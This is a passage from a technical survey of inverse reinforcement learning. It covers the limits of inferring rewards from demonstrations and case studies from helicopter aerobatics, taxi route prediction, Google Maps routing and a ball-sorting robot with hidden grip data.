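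Skalse and Abate call this operation S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Under all three standard models, demonstrations don't determine how the reward is divided among those states. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations in one world therefore can't guarantee good behaviour in any other, however small the difference in dynamics. In their example, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right may also carry it diagonally up or down. Two reward functions give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right. When the grid is no longer slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

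Shaped rewards can also lead the learner to the wrong choice when the discount factor changes. If the learner plans with the rewards in the table but without discounting, the road totals 26 − 31 − 1 = −6 and the path totals −5, so it takes the path. Under the original rewards, the road would still be better, with a total of −3 against −5 for the path. If the potential at the milestone were 300 instead of 30, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 would be enough to reverse the choice.

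Watching the demonstrator in more than one world is a way out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model, and write down every reward function that fits the policy π in one world:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T gives the probability of each next state s′, the sum runs over those states, and λ sets how much the demonstrator's choices vary at random. The function v gives the value of each state to the demonstrator, and the learner may choose any v. With v = 0, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of how often she takes it, as though she never looked ahead. Other choices of v explain the same actions partly by the states she expects to reach, so the learner can't tell from the record whether she chose an action for its immediate reward or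 for the states it leads to.

With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy gives only three independent numbers per state, because the four probabilities add up to 1. Those 300 numbers leave 100 unknowns, one value of v for each state.

Suppose the same person, with the same reward function, acts in a second world with different dynamics or a different discount factor. If two candidate reward functions both fit her behaviour in the first world, their difference must have the form w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) for some function w. If both also fit in the second world, their difference must also have this form with the second world's dynamics and discount factor and some function w̃. Equating the two expressions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns in the example. Cao and colleagues call the two worlds *value-distinguishing* if the equations hold only when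 w or w̃ is constant. The candidates can then differ only by a constant, which affects no decision.

The theorem requires only two worlds, but they must meet strict conditions. The demonstrator's actions must have varied enough effects. The traveller's map would fail this condition because she has only one real choice, so two worlds would reveal only two facts about her. The worlds must also differ substantially. If they are nearly alike, the equations are close to redundant, and a small error in the estimated policy becomes a large error in the reward.

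The theorem also attaches rewards to states and actions, not to outcomes, and assumes these rewards are the same in both worlds. The traveller loses reward only when she ends up in mud, so setting out for the road has a lower expected reward in fog than on a clear day. The theorem would apply to her only if a designer made "standing in the mud" a separate state.

Demonstrations in extra worlds take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the worlds well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner first cycle through all the available dynamics to roughly estimate the reward, then request demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. They prove that the learned reward transfers to any dynamics, and that the rate of learning doesn't depend on the number of available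 worlds. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

### Rewards that a new learner can use

Many recent methods produce a reward function that a new learner can't use even in the original environment, let alone a different one. These methods train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and use its output as the reward. That output corrects behaviour close to what the learner is doing at the time, so it may give little guidance to a new learner that starts out moving at random.

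Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also train a classifier, but they use it to update a lasting reward function. In each round they change the reward, then improve the policy while keeping it within a "trust region", which limits how far it may move from the previous policy. They prove that the new policy is the best one, in the maximum entropy sense, for a smaller reward change in the same direction, though not yet for the full change. They therefore reduce the reward change from size ε to ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back. This keeps the policy and the reward matched without a complete round of reinforcement learning each time.

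They tested the result by freezing the learned reward, discarding the policy and training a new one from scratch, first in the same simulated world and then in an altered one. The table gives normalised scores, with the demonstrator at about 1. AIRL is a classifier-based method from 2018 designed to recover rewards.

| Task, and how the world changed | Diwan and colleagues: original training / retrained / retrained in changed world | AIRL: the same |
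|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze; maze flipped | 1.03 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.06 |
| Four-legged "ant"; front legs shortened and disabled | 0.91 / 0.63 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.10 / 0.42 |
| "Half-cheetah" runner; headwind | 0.83 / 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.39 / 0.08 / 0.16 |
| "Half-cheetah" runner; gravity as on Mars | 0.83 / 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.39 / 0.08 / −0.10 |

This is an advance, though the Mars result is poor, and on a one-legged hopping task AIRL did better in the original training (0.68 against 0.49). It is consistent with Skalse and Abate, who ruled out a guarantee of success but not success in particular cases. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains ill-posed, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one setting can lead to different behaviour in another. The reward function in these tests was also a weighted sum of features, which excludes many of the stranger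 candidates. And the demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward, so assuming that they were pursuing one was about as safe as it can be.

### Small mistakes about the demonstrator

With a human demonstrator, the learner's model of how reward leads to behaviour is certain to be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate. For the Boltzmann-rational model, a wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. If the learner needs only the best policy and not the full ranking of policies, the demonstrator needn't be Boltzmann-rational, as long as she tries every action sometimes and takes the best one most often. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates a wrong weight on randomness, but no other error if the learner needs the full ranking, and the optimality model tolerates no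 errors.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated.

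A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake the traveller's impatience for a stronger dislike of mud than she has. Suppose the last stretch of the road is a steep climb that costs her 10, and her discount factor is 0.5. From the fork, the road costs her 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4 and the path costs 5, so she takes the road. A learner that includes the climb but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 puts the road's cost at 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10. It then infers from her choice that the path costs at least 10, and so that mud costs her at least 9 on top of the walking, when it actually costs her 4. If psychologists are right that people's discounting doesn't follow any single factor, no discount factor would be correct.

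The worst cases rely on very odd reward functions. For a change from 0.9 to 0.91 to matter at the fork, the traveller had to gain 269 on one stretch and lose 301 on the next. A learner that favours modest rewards would rarely propose that. Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed policy can mislead a learner, but they concede that the proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which real demonstrators probably don't have. They also report that experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in 2021 found large errors from wrong models of human behaviour, and smaller errors when the models were less wrong. Better models therefore probably help in practice, but the theorems show that large errors remain possible however close a model comes to being correct.

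### A planner and its mirror image

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrator is at least trying to get a high reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the policy p(R) and must infer both R and p from it.

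For any planner p, define its negative, −p, as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. If p picks the action with the highest total, −p picks the one with the lowest. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The traveller who dislikes mud and long walks and chooses well takes the road, which scores −2.71 against −5 for the path. A traveller with the opposite reward, who loves mud and long walks but always makes the worst choice, also takes the road, because it scores +2.71 against +5 for the path. Observations from a second world would distinguish two shaped rewards, but they can't distinguish these two travellers, who act alike in every world. If the real traveller has reward R and chooses well, an assistant that wrongly infers she has reward −R and chooses badly, and then competently pursues −R for her, will seek out whatever she likes least.

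Other pairs of planner and reward function also fit. She may have no preferences and a planner that takes the road regardless. Or she may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does. Any reward function fits with some planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this leaves an assistant with no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible.

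The usual way to choose among theories that fit the data equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner p and reward function R by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes a couple of minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple. The pair with no preferences, whose planner just follows the policy, is about as simple or simpler. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy with hardly any extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy alone, and the pair with no preferences adds almost nothing to that minimum.

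A sensible account of a person adds a great deal of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to include how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, along with the same details for hundreds of other biases. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour the absurd explanations. They support this conjecture with examples, not a proof. The mirror-image result is firmer because it needs only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length, though somebody could invent a perverse language where this fails.

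Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody would take the mirror-image traveller seriously. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often reach the same verdict. Since behaviour alone can't settle the matter, they must share some starting assumptions, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Standard methods already contain one. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has ruled out, before seeing any data, the traveller who chooses as badly as possible.

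An assumption like that rules out the mirror image, but it does little to settle less clear-cut cases. Someone who has taken the same road for twenty years may love it, or may never have considered another. People disagree about such cases. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational. Any assumption precise enough to settle these cases will favour one disputed interpretation over another.

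Another reply is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the demonstrator's planner and the reward function in separate steps. Armstrong and Mindermann, who saw an early version, call it a promising first try. The method assumes either that the demonstrator is close to noisily rational or that the learner can first study the planner on tasks where it already knows the reward. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the second requires somebody to supply the known rewards. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties. The learner may also mistake a sensible response for bias if the record omits what the demonstrator was responding to.

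The learner could also ask the traveller whether she minds mud. Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other sources of data, and her answer would rule out many of the shaped and redistributed candidates. Under a strict reading of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, though, speaking is another kind of behaviour, and a traveller who planned everything backwards would also say the opposite of what she wants. Her answer counts as evidence only if the learner assumes that she mostly means what she says, which is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human irrationality. Even so, people's reports of their own values can shift with the order of the questions.

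## Helicopter pilots and taxi drivers: estimating states from sensors

The ambiguities in the last section remain even when the learner has a perfect record of states and actions. Outside a simulator, researchers must first make that record. In 2008, a group at Stanford taught a model helicopter to fly aerobatics from a human pilot's demonstrations, and a group at Carnegie Mellon learned the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Both groups had to build their tables of states and actions from raw sensor readings, which was much of the work.

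### Where the helicopter was

The helicopter was a competition-class radio-controlled model, 135 centimetres long and weighing about 5 kilograms. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) introduced the learning method in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, and Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) described the whole system in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*.

The state consisted of 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. No single instrument measures all of them. A unit on the helicopter measured acceleration, rotation and the Earth's magnetic field 333 times a second. A computer can add up accelerations to get velocity, and velocities to get position, but the errors add up too. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared, about a hundredth of gravity, produces a position error of 5 metres after ten seconds.

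The learner therefore needed separate position readings. Satellite positioning was accurate to about 2 centimetres, but only while the antenna pointed at the sky, so it didn't work for a helicopter flying upside down. For aerobatics, the group triangulated the helicopter's position from two or more cameras on the ground. This gave five readings a second, accurate to about 25 centimetres when the helicopter was 40 metres away.

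A computer on the ground combined all these readings with a *Kalman filter*, which repeatedly predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction when new readings arrive. The filter gives more weight to whichever is more reliable, the prediction or the reading. Suppose it predicts an altitude of 10 metres, with a typical error of 50 centimetres, and the cameras measure 11 metres, with a typical error of 25 centimetres. The weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, so the camera reading counts four times as much as the prediction and the estimate is 10.8 metres.

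The filter also estimated the slowly drifting errors of the gyroscopes. The group first set the assumed size of each error by hand, but an algorithm that fitted these sizes to the flight data gave significantly better estimates, especially when the helicopter was rotating fast.

In simulator tests, noise in the estimated states and the delay from smoothing the sensor readings affected the learner's flying most. Random disturbances to the helicopter's motion had little effect.

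### What the pilot did

The actions were easier to record, because the pilot was already sending them by radio. Two of his four controls tilted the helicopter, one turned its nose and one changed the lift from the main rotor. Abbeel and colleagues put a duplicate of the helicopter's radio receiver on the ground, where it picked up the same signals.

These signals didn't exactly match the pilot's stick positions, because the transmitter mixed some of the controls together before sending them. The group moved the sticks to known positions, recorded the signals and worked out how to reverse the mixing. When the computer was flying, the receiver picked up the computer's commands instead of the pilot's. The computer therefore added a small offset to one channel so that the log showed who was in control.

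This is an example of *teleoperation*, in which the demonstrator performs the task by steering the robot. The learner could send the same commands as the pilot, so nobody had to translate human movements into helicopter movements.

### The air that nobody measured

The learner also needed the dynamics, and no textbook model predicts a helicopter's motion accurately from its dimensions. The pilot flew for 20 minutes, moving each control through its range, while the computer logged states and controls 100 times a second. Abbeel and colleagues then fitted a simple model to the log. For example, the rate at which the helicopter's roll speeds up or slows down is roughly

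change in p = Bp + Cu + D + noise

where p is the present rate of roll, u is the left–right control, and B, C and D are numbers that make the model fit the flight data.

This was good enough for hovering and gentle flight. In aerobatics, the model's predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by three times the acceleration due to gravity. Abbeel and colleagues attributed these errors mainly to missing information in the state. A helicopter stirs up the air around it, and the moving air then affects how it flies, but none of the 12 numbers describes the air.

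Instead of trying to measure the airflow, they used the time since the start of the manoeuvre as a stand-in. If the pilot flies the same loop several times, the air is probably in a similar condition at the same point in each loop. The learner can therefore fit a separate model for each moment, giving most weight to data from nearby moments:

W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

Here t is the moment being modelled and t′ is the moment a reading was taken. If σ is one second, a reading taken one second from t gets 37 per cent of the full weight, and one taken two seconds from t gets 2 per cent.

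The corrections work only near the manoeuvre the pilot demonstrated. They also require the learner to know which moments in different flights correspond, and even a skilled pilot never flies a manoeuvre twice at exactly the same speed.

### One intended flight from several imperfect ones

For each manoeuvre, the pilot gave about ten demonstrations, and the group kept the best five or so. Simply averaging them would fail. If one demonstration is half a flip ahead of another, the helicopter is upside down in one when it is upright in the other, and the average of their states may describe a motion no helicopter can perform.

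Coates and colleagues assumed that the pilot had one intended trajectory in mind and that each demonstration was a distorted recording of it. At moment j of a demonstration, the recorded state and controls are

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + drift + noise

where z is the intended trajectory and τ(j) is the point on it that the pilot had reached. The drift term allows for a helicopter that slowly wanders off its spot during a flip. The intended trajectory also has to obey the dynamics, including any errors in the basic model that appear consistently across the demonstrations.

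The learner knows neither z nor τ, so it alternates between them:

1. Start by spreading each demonstration evenly along the intended trajectory.
2. Treat that alignment as correct and estimate the intended trajectory with a Kalman smoother, which works like the filter but also uses later readings.
3. Treat the estimated trajectory as correct and find the best alignment of each demonstration with it. This is *dynamic time warping*, a technique from speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds.
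4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the answers settle.

The intended trajectory has about twice as many time steps as a demonstration. The pilot can advance one, two or three of these steps between recorded moments, so he can fly slower or faster than intended. Coates and colleagues had no proof that the alternation finds the best answer, but it worked well in their experiments.

The researchers could also add advice, such as that a good flip stays in one place, by treating it as another noisy measurement. The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's own, even though the researchers had not specified that loops should be round.

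The method infers the trajectory the pilot was trying to fly, but it doesn't recover a reward function in the sense of the earlier sections. The group chose the reward function themselves, as a penalty for straying from the inferred trajectory. They found that a wide range of such penalties worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the trajectory almost exactly. Choosing the reward function by hand avoids the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but the result is much less general than a reward function for good flying. For example, if a tree stood in the way, the penalty alone would not make the helicopter go round it.

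### The manoeuvres

Before this method, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues had achieved four aerobatic manoeuvres: a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel (*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, 2006). They specified the target trajectories for the flips and rolls by hand. With inferred trajectories, the helicopter's typical position error in rolls fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3.

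The clearest gain was in the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The group had repeatedly failed to fly a tic-toc with a hand-written trajectory, but the helicopter flew the inferred trajectory on the first attempt.

It also performed whole airshows with no pauses between manoeuvres. The typical position error was 3.29 metres on its first autonomous airshow and fell to 1.75 metres after the group added data from the helicopter's own flights to the dynamics model. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. This was possible because his mistakes differed from flight to flight and largely cancelled out. A mistake he made every time would have become part of the intended trajectory.

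Two later manoeuvres needed more than a new set of demonstrations. One was "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips in place. Abbeel and colleagues designed a controller that ignored which way the nose pointed and then added a constant spin of 320 degrees a second.

The group also landed the helicopter with the engine off, when only the air passing through the rotor keeps it turning. In normal flight, an automatic device holds the rotor's speed nearly constant, so the state can omit it. Without the engine, the rotor can slow so much that the helicopter crashes, so the group had to add rotor speed to the state. They measured it with a magnet on the rotor shaft and a sensor beside it, and added a sonar unit to measure height. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage.

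### From satellite readings to streets and turns

A taxi has far fewer possible paths than a helicopter because it stays on the roads. Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who carried GPS loggers for 12 weeks. The loggers recorded over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving.

The states were road segments and the actions were the available moves from one segment to the next. The road network around Pittsburgh gave more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The loggers recorded only positions, with some error, about every 6 to 10 seconds. A taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 80 to 130 metres in that time, so it can pass a junction between recordings.

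Working out which roads a vehicle used from such readings is called *map matching*. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this with a particle filter, which they describe in a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. The filter simulates many taxis driving around the road network and repeatedly concentrates on those that best fit the readings. It uses a motion model, based on recorded changes of speed, to describe how taxis move, and an *observation model* to give the probability of each reading when the taxi is at a particular place.

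For example, a reading may fall between two parallel streets, with some imaginary taxis on each. If the real taxi then turns where only one of the streets has a junction, the imaginary taxis on the other street can't follow. The filter drops them, so the later reading shows which street the taxi was on earlier.

Once the filter has identified the road segments, inferring the driver's actions takes little extra work, because two successive segments show which turn the driver took between them. The dynamics also take little work to specify, because the map lists where each turn leads and a driver who chooses a turn nearly always completes it.

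The researchers still had to decide where each trip ended, because the reward depends on reaching a destination. They treated a long enough stop as the end of a trip. This is unreliable with taxis, because letting out a passenger can look the same as waiting at a traffic light. They ended up with about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent for being too short, too noisy or too full of loops.

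### How well the learned preferences predicted routes

Ziebart and colleagues described each route with 22 features for the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers from a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The learner had to predict the route of each trip from its start and end.

The table compares it with three alternatives. The fastest-route method uses only estimated travel times. Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make each driver's route better than every other route by a clear margin. The action-based method scores each turn separately, as the earlier Bayesian methods did. Its figures are for the best route under its learned weights.

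| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy method did best, and the differences were statistically significant. But most of its improvement over the fastest route came from learning preferences by either method, since the action-based method also gained over 5 of the 6.4 percentage points in the first column.

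In the companion paper, the group used 80 per cent of the trips for training and added traffic reports, the time of day and an adjustable cost for each road segment. The figures rose to 82.6 and 61.0 per cent. A method based on how often drivers had made each turn before reached at most 62.5 and 30.1 per cent. It could not choose at junctions where it had little data, whereas a preference for main roads applies even on streets that no taxi in the data had used.

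A weakness of these figures is that the "correct" routes in the test are also estimated from sensor data by the particle filter. If the filter regularly put taxis on the wrong one of two parallel streets, the learner would score higher for repeating the mistake. Requiring a match of only 90 per cent makes the score less sensitive to small errors, but errors that occur in both the training and test routes would still go undetected.

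### When part of the route is missing

GPS receivers sometimes lose their signal for more than a few seconds. The simplest response is to drop the missing stretch and learn from the connected pieces. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) instead adds up the probabilities of all the routes the driver could have taken through the gap.

Suppose the record shows a taxi on street A and next on street D. Under the learner's current guess at the reward function, a driver on A turns into B 70 per cent of the time and into C 30 per cent of the time. Half the drivers on B continue to D, and all those on C do. The probability of getting from A to D is then

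0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

The learner adjusts the reward function to make the recorded trips as probable as possible, and it can use the 0.65 for this without deciding between B and C.

A real network has too many routes to list, so Mai and colleagues write one equation for each street instead. The weight on a street is the sum of the weights on the streets leading into it, each multiplied by the probability of making that turn. A computer can solve these equations together, and one set handles every gap in the trips to the same destination, so the amount of computation hardly grows with the number of gaps.

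They tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips in a network of 7,288 road segments. The trips were complete, so they made gaps by deleting a run of consecutive segments from each one. They measured how well the reward function learned from the damaged trips explained the complete ones. When the chance of deleting a segment was below 40 per cent, all the methods did about equally well, including the one that ignored the gaps. As that chance rose towards 90 per cent, summing over all the routes did clearly better.

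The other methods in the test filled each gap using only routes up to a fixed limit of five or eight segments. When the gaps were large, these methods did worse than a method that ignored the gaps, because the true route was often longer than the limit and they learned from the wrong routes.

Summing over routes can't recover information missing from the record. If the record shows only that the traveller was at the fork and later in the village, both routes fit, and their probabilities add up to 1 regardless of how she feels about mud. The method correctly learns nothing from that trip, whereas a method that guessed her route might learn something false.

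The deleted segments were also chosen at random, whereas real gaps occur where tunnels and tall buildings block the signal. A real gap is therefore more likely on some routes than on others, and may be evidence of where the driver went. *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022) extended the tests to other route choice models, using car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, but again removed segments at random from complete trips.

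Map matching raises the same issue even when no readings are missing. Once the particle filter has picked a route, the learner treats that route as certain, even if another was almost as likely. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) argues that the learner should keep the uncertainty about the route in its observation model and sum over the feasible routes.

### Google Maps

The largest of these studies, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023), uses the same kind of states. It applies inverse reinforcement learning to a worldwide network of 200 million road segments, using 110 million routes for training and another 10 million for testing, all from a two-week period.

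The scale is a practical reason to learn a reward function instead of a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy table would need separate entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations. The reward for using a road doesn't depend on the destination, so Google can calculate it once for every segment and then use a standard search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

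Computing the maximum entropy formula over such a network is slow, so Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, simplified the map and changed the model of the driver. The modelled driver chooses probabilistically for the first few segments, then takes the single best route. With ten probabilistic steps, training was 70 per cent faster than with the full formula and the routes were slightly more accurate. The final worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on one graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

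They compared it with the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in fewer cities, it rose from about 45 to 56 per cent, a relative gain of 24.1 per cent.

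Little of this came from the new algorithm, which beat the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method by less than half a per cent. Much more came from giving each road segment its own adjustable reward. In nine test cities, this raised an ordinary maximum entropy model's exact-match rate for cars from 45 to 49 per cent.

Some of those rewards have nothing to do with what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the learner gave that segment a large positive reward to cancel the penalty for private roads. The routes improved, but the reward function now contained a correction to the map. If someone fixed the map and kept the reward, the learner would overvalue the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect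 users' real preferences.

The recordings came from people using the app for directions. They had entered a destination, which solves the taxi study's problem of finding where a trip ends. But people often follow the directions, so some of the recorded choices probably reflect the app's earlier recommendations as well as the drivers' own preferences. The researchers also removed trips with loops, poor GPS quality or unusual length. This makes the states more reliable but may also remove real behaviour, such as driving around to look for parking.

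### A short list of states and sensors to match

The helicopter and road studies worked because people agreed on a limited set of states before the learning began and had sensors that could estimate them. A helicopter's motion can be described by 12 numbers, and a car's location by one entry in a list of roads.

Measuring states and actions took very different amounts of equipment. For one pilot, the Stanford group needed almost half a kilogram of equipment on the helicopter, plus calibrated cameras, a duplicate receiver and a ground computer. The taxi study needed only a small logger for each driver, but it relied on an existing detailed digital map. Google could use its customers' phones and its own map.

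Both approaches also used adjustable numbers to compensate for what the states left out. The helicopter's corrections for each moment compensated for the missing airflow, and the rewards for individual roads compensated for omissions and errors in the map. These numbers improve predictions where the learner has data, but they don't carry over to a new manoeuvre or a new city, where a reward function is supposed to be most useful.

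Engineers can sometimes add a sensor to measure a missing physical quantity, such as rotor speed, but a driver's knowledge is harder to record. The taxi drivers rated sporting events as a strong influence on their routes, at 4.27 on a five-point scale. The group's traffic reports covered accidents, congestion and closures, but neither the reports nor the GPS logger recorded the knowledge that leads a driver to avoid the stadium an hour before the crowds arrive.

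## The ball-sorting robot: part of each action hidden

In the helicopter study, a duplicate receiver picked up every command the pilot sent, but cameras pointed at a person's hands record only part of each action. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, wanted a robot to learn to sort fruit by watching people do it. Ripe fruit bruises unless the sorter holds it gently, but neither video nor motion capture shows how hard a hand is squeezing.

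This experiment used 24 balls instead of fruit. Six red and six green balls were soft clay, and six black and six white balls were hard. People sorted the black and red balls into one bin and the white and green balls into another, without squashing the clay. Eight cameras tracked markers on the sorter's arm and wrist, and a video camera recorded the scene. The recordings show when the person grabbed or released a ball, which type it was and where it went, but not whether the grip was gentle or firm.

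The learner's reward function is a weighted sum of 12 features. For each type of ball, three features record release in the first bin, release in the second bin, and gentle handling.

### Why ignoring the grip teaches the learner nothing about it

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning corrects each feature's weight using the *gradient*, which is the gap between the feature's average in the recordings and its predicted average. The learner can't calculate the gradient for gentle handling because it can't count the gentle grabs in the recordings.

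The simplest response is to leave every grab and release out of both averages. The count of gentle grabs is then zero in both averages, whatever the weight, so the gradient is also zero. The weight therefore never changes, even with more recordings. In the experiment, the weights for gentle handling stayed at zero for all four types of ball.

A robot with that reward function has no reason to be gentle. It has some reason to grip firmly, because a firm grip got more balls into the bins. The robot arm dropped 17 per cent of the balls it held gently and 11 per cent of those it held firmly.

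### Guessing the grip and refitting the reward

Bogert and colleagues used *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical technique for incomplete data. It alternates between filling in the missing data and fitting the model:

1. Start with random weights.
2. For each recorded sort, list every way of filling in the missing grips. Use the current weights and the dynamics to work out how probable each one is.
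3. Count the features in each completed version and average the counts, giving more weight to the more probable versions.
4. Treat these averages as if the cameras had recorded them, and fit new weights with the ordinary maximum entropy method.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the weights no longer change.

In symbols, the average that the learner uses for feature k is

Σ P̃(Y) Σ P(Z | Y, θ) φₖ(Y, Z)

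Y is the visible part of a recording, P̃(Y) is how often it occurs, Z is one way of filling in the hidden part, and θ is the current list of weights. The first sum runs over the recordings and the second over the ways of filling in each one.

Suppose a person grabs red clay balls ten times, six times slowly and four times quickly, and that 70 per cent of gentle grabs are slow but only 30 per cent of firm grabs are. If the starting weights imply that the person is gentle half the time, each slow grab has a 70 per cent chance of being gentle and each quick one a 30 per cent chance. The learner therefore counts 6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.4 gentle grabs, and raises the weight on gentle handling until its model predicts that many.

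With the new weights, a slow grab is gentle with probability 0.73 and a quick one with probability 0.33, so the expected number of gentle grabs is 5.7. This number rises over further rounds and settles at 7.5. The model then predicts 7.5 × 0.7 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 6 slow grabs, the same number as in the recording.

The loop can converge to different answers from different starting weights, so Bogert and colleagues ran it several times and kept the answer with the highest entropy.

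### What the robot did with the balls

Each method learned from one person sorting 24 balls once. The robot arm then sorted 24 balls using each learned reward function. As a control, the researchers also ran the ordinary maximum entropy method with data on which grip the person had used.

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Earlier occlusion method | 21 | 3 | 5 |
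| Expectation-maximisation | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control, told the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier method also compares only what the cameras recorded, but it searches for weights without using the gradient, so it can change the weights of features missing from the recordings. It correctly learned to hold the red clay gently, but it also learned to hold the hard balls gently, which was unnecessary, and the green clay firmly.

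The results are weaker evidence than 24 independent trials would be, because the robot's policy chooses one grip for each type of ball. The earlier method damaged five balls, all because of a single wrong choice about green clay. The new method chose correctly for both red and green clay, but only narrowly for green. It gave gentle handling a weight of 0.37 for red clay and only 0.0109 for green, while the control's weights were 0.5 and 0.4991.

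The new method also gave a weight of 0.1647 to putting a green ball in the correct bin. If the robot earns the handling reward even when it drops the ball, a gentle sort is worth 0.83 × 0.1647 + 0.0109, or about 0.1476, and a firm one is worth 0.89 × 0.1647, or about 0.1466. The robot behaved as well as the control when it used the reward function the method recovered, but if its gripper had dropped 18 per cent of gently held balls instead of 17, the firm grip would have been worth more and the robot would have squashed the green clay.

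### A fugitive in the forest

In the ball experiment, only the grip was hidden. Bogert and colleagues also tested *occlusion*, in which something completely blocks the learner's view of the demonstrator. In their simulation, a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors to reach a safe one. The fugitive can try to move in any of four directions and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Forest covers some sectors, where the drone can see neither the fugitive's position nor its actions.

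The learner received up to 50 trajectories of five steps each. The researchers knew the true reward function in this test, so they could measure how much reward a policy based on the learned function would lose.

When nothing was hidden, expectation-maximisation gave the same results as the ordinary maximum entropy method, as it should. The forest then covered a whole column of the grid, including the safe sector and a sector the fugitive avoided. The method that ignored the hidden parts never learned about either sector, and its error stayed well above zero. The errors of the earlier occlusion method and expectation-maximisation both fell to zero as the number of trajectories grew.

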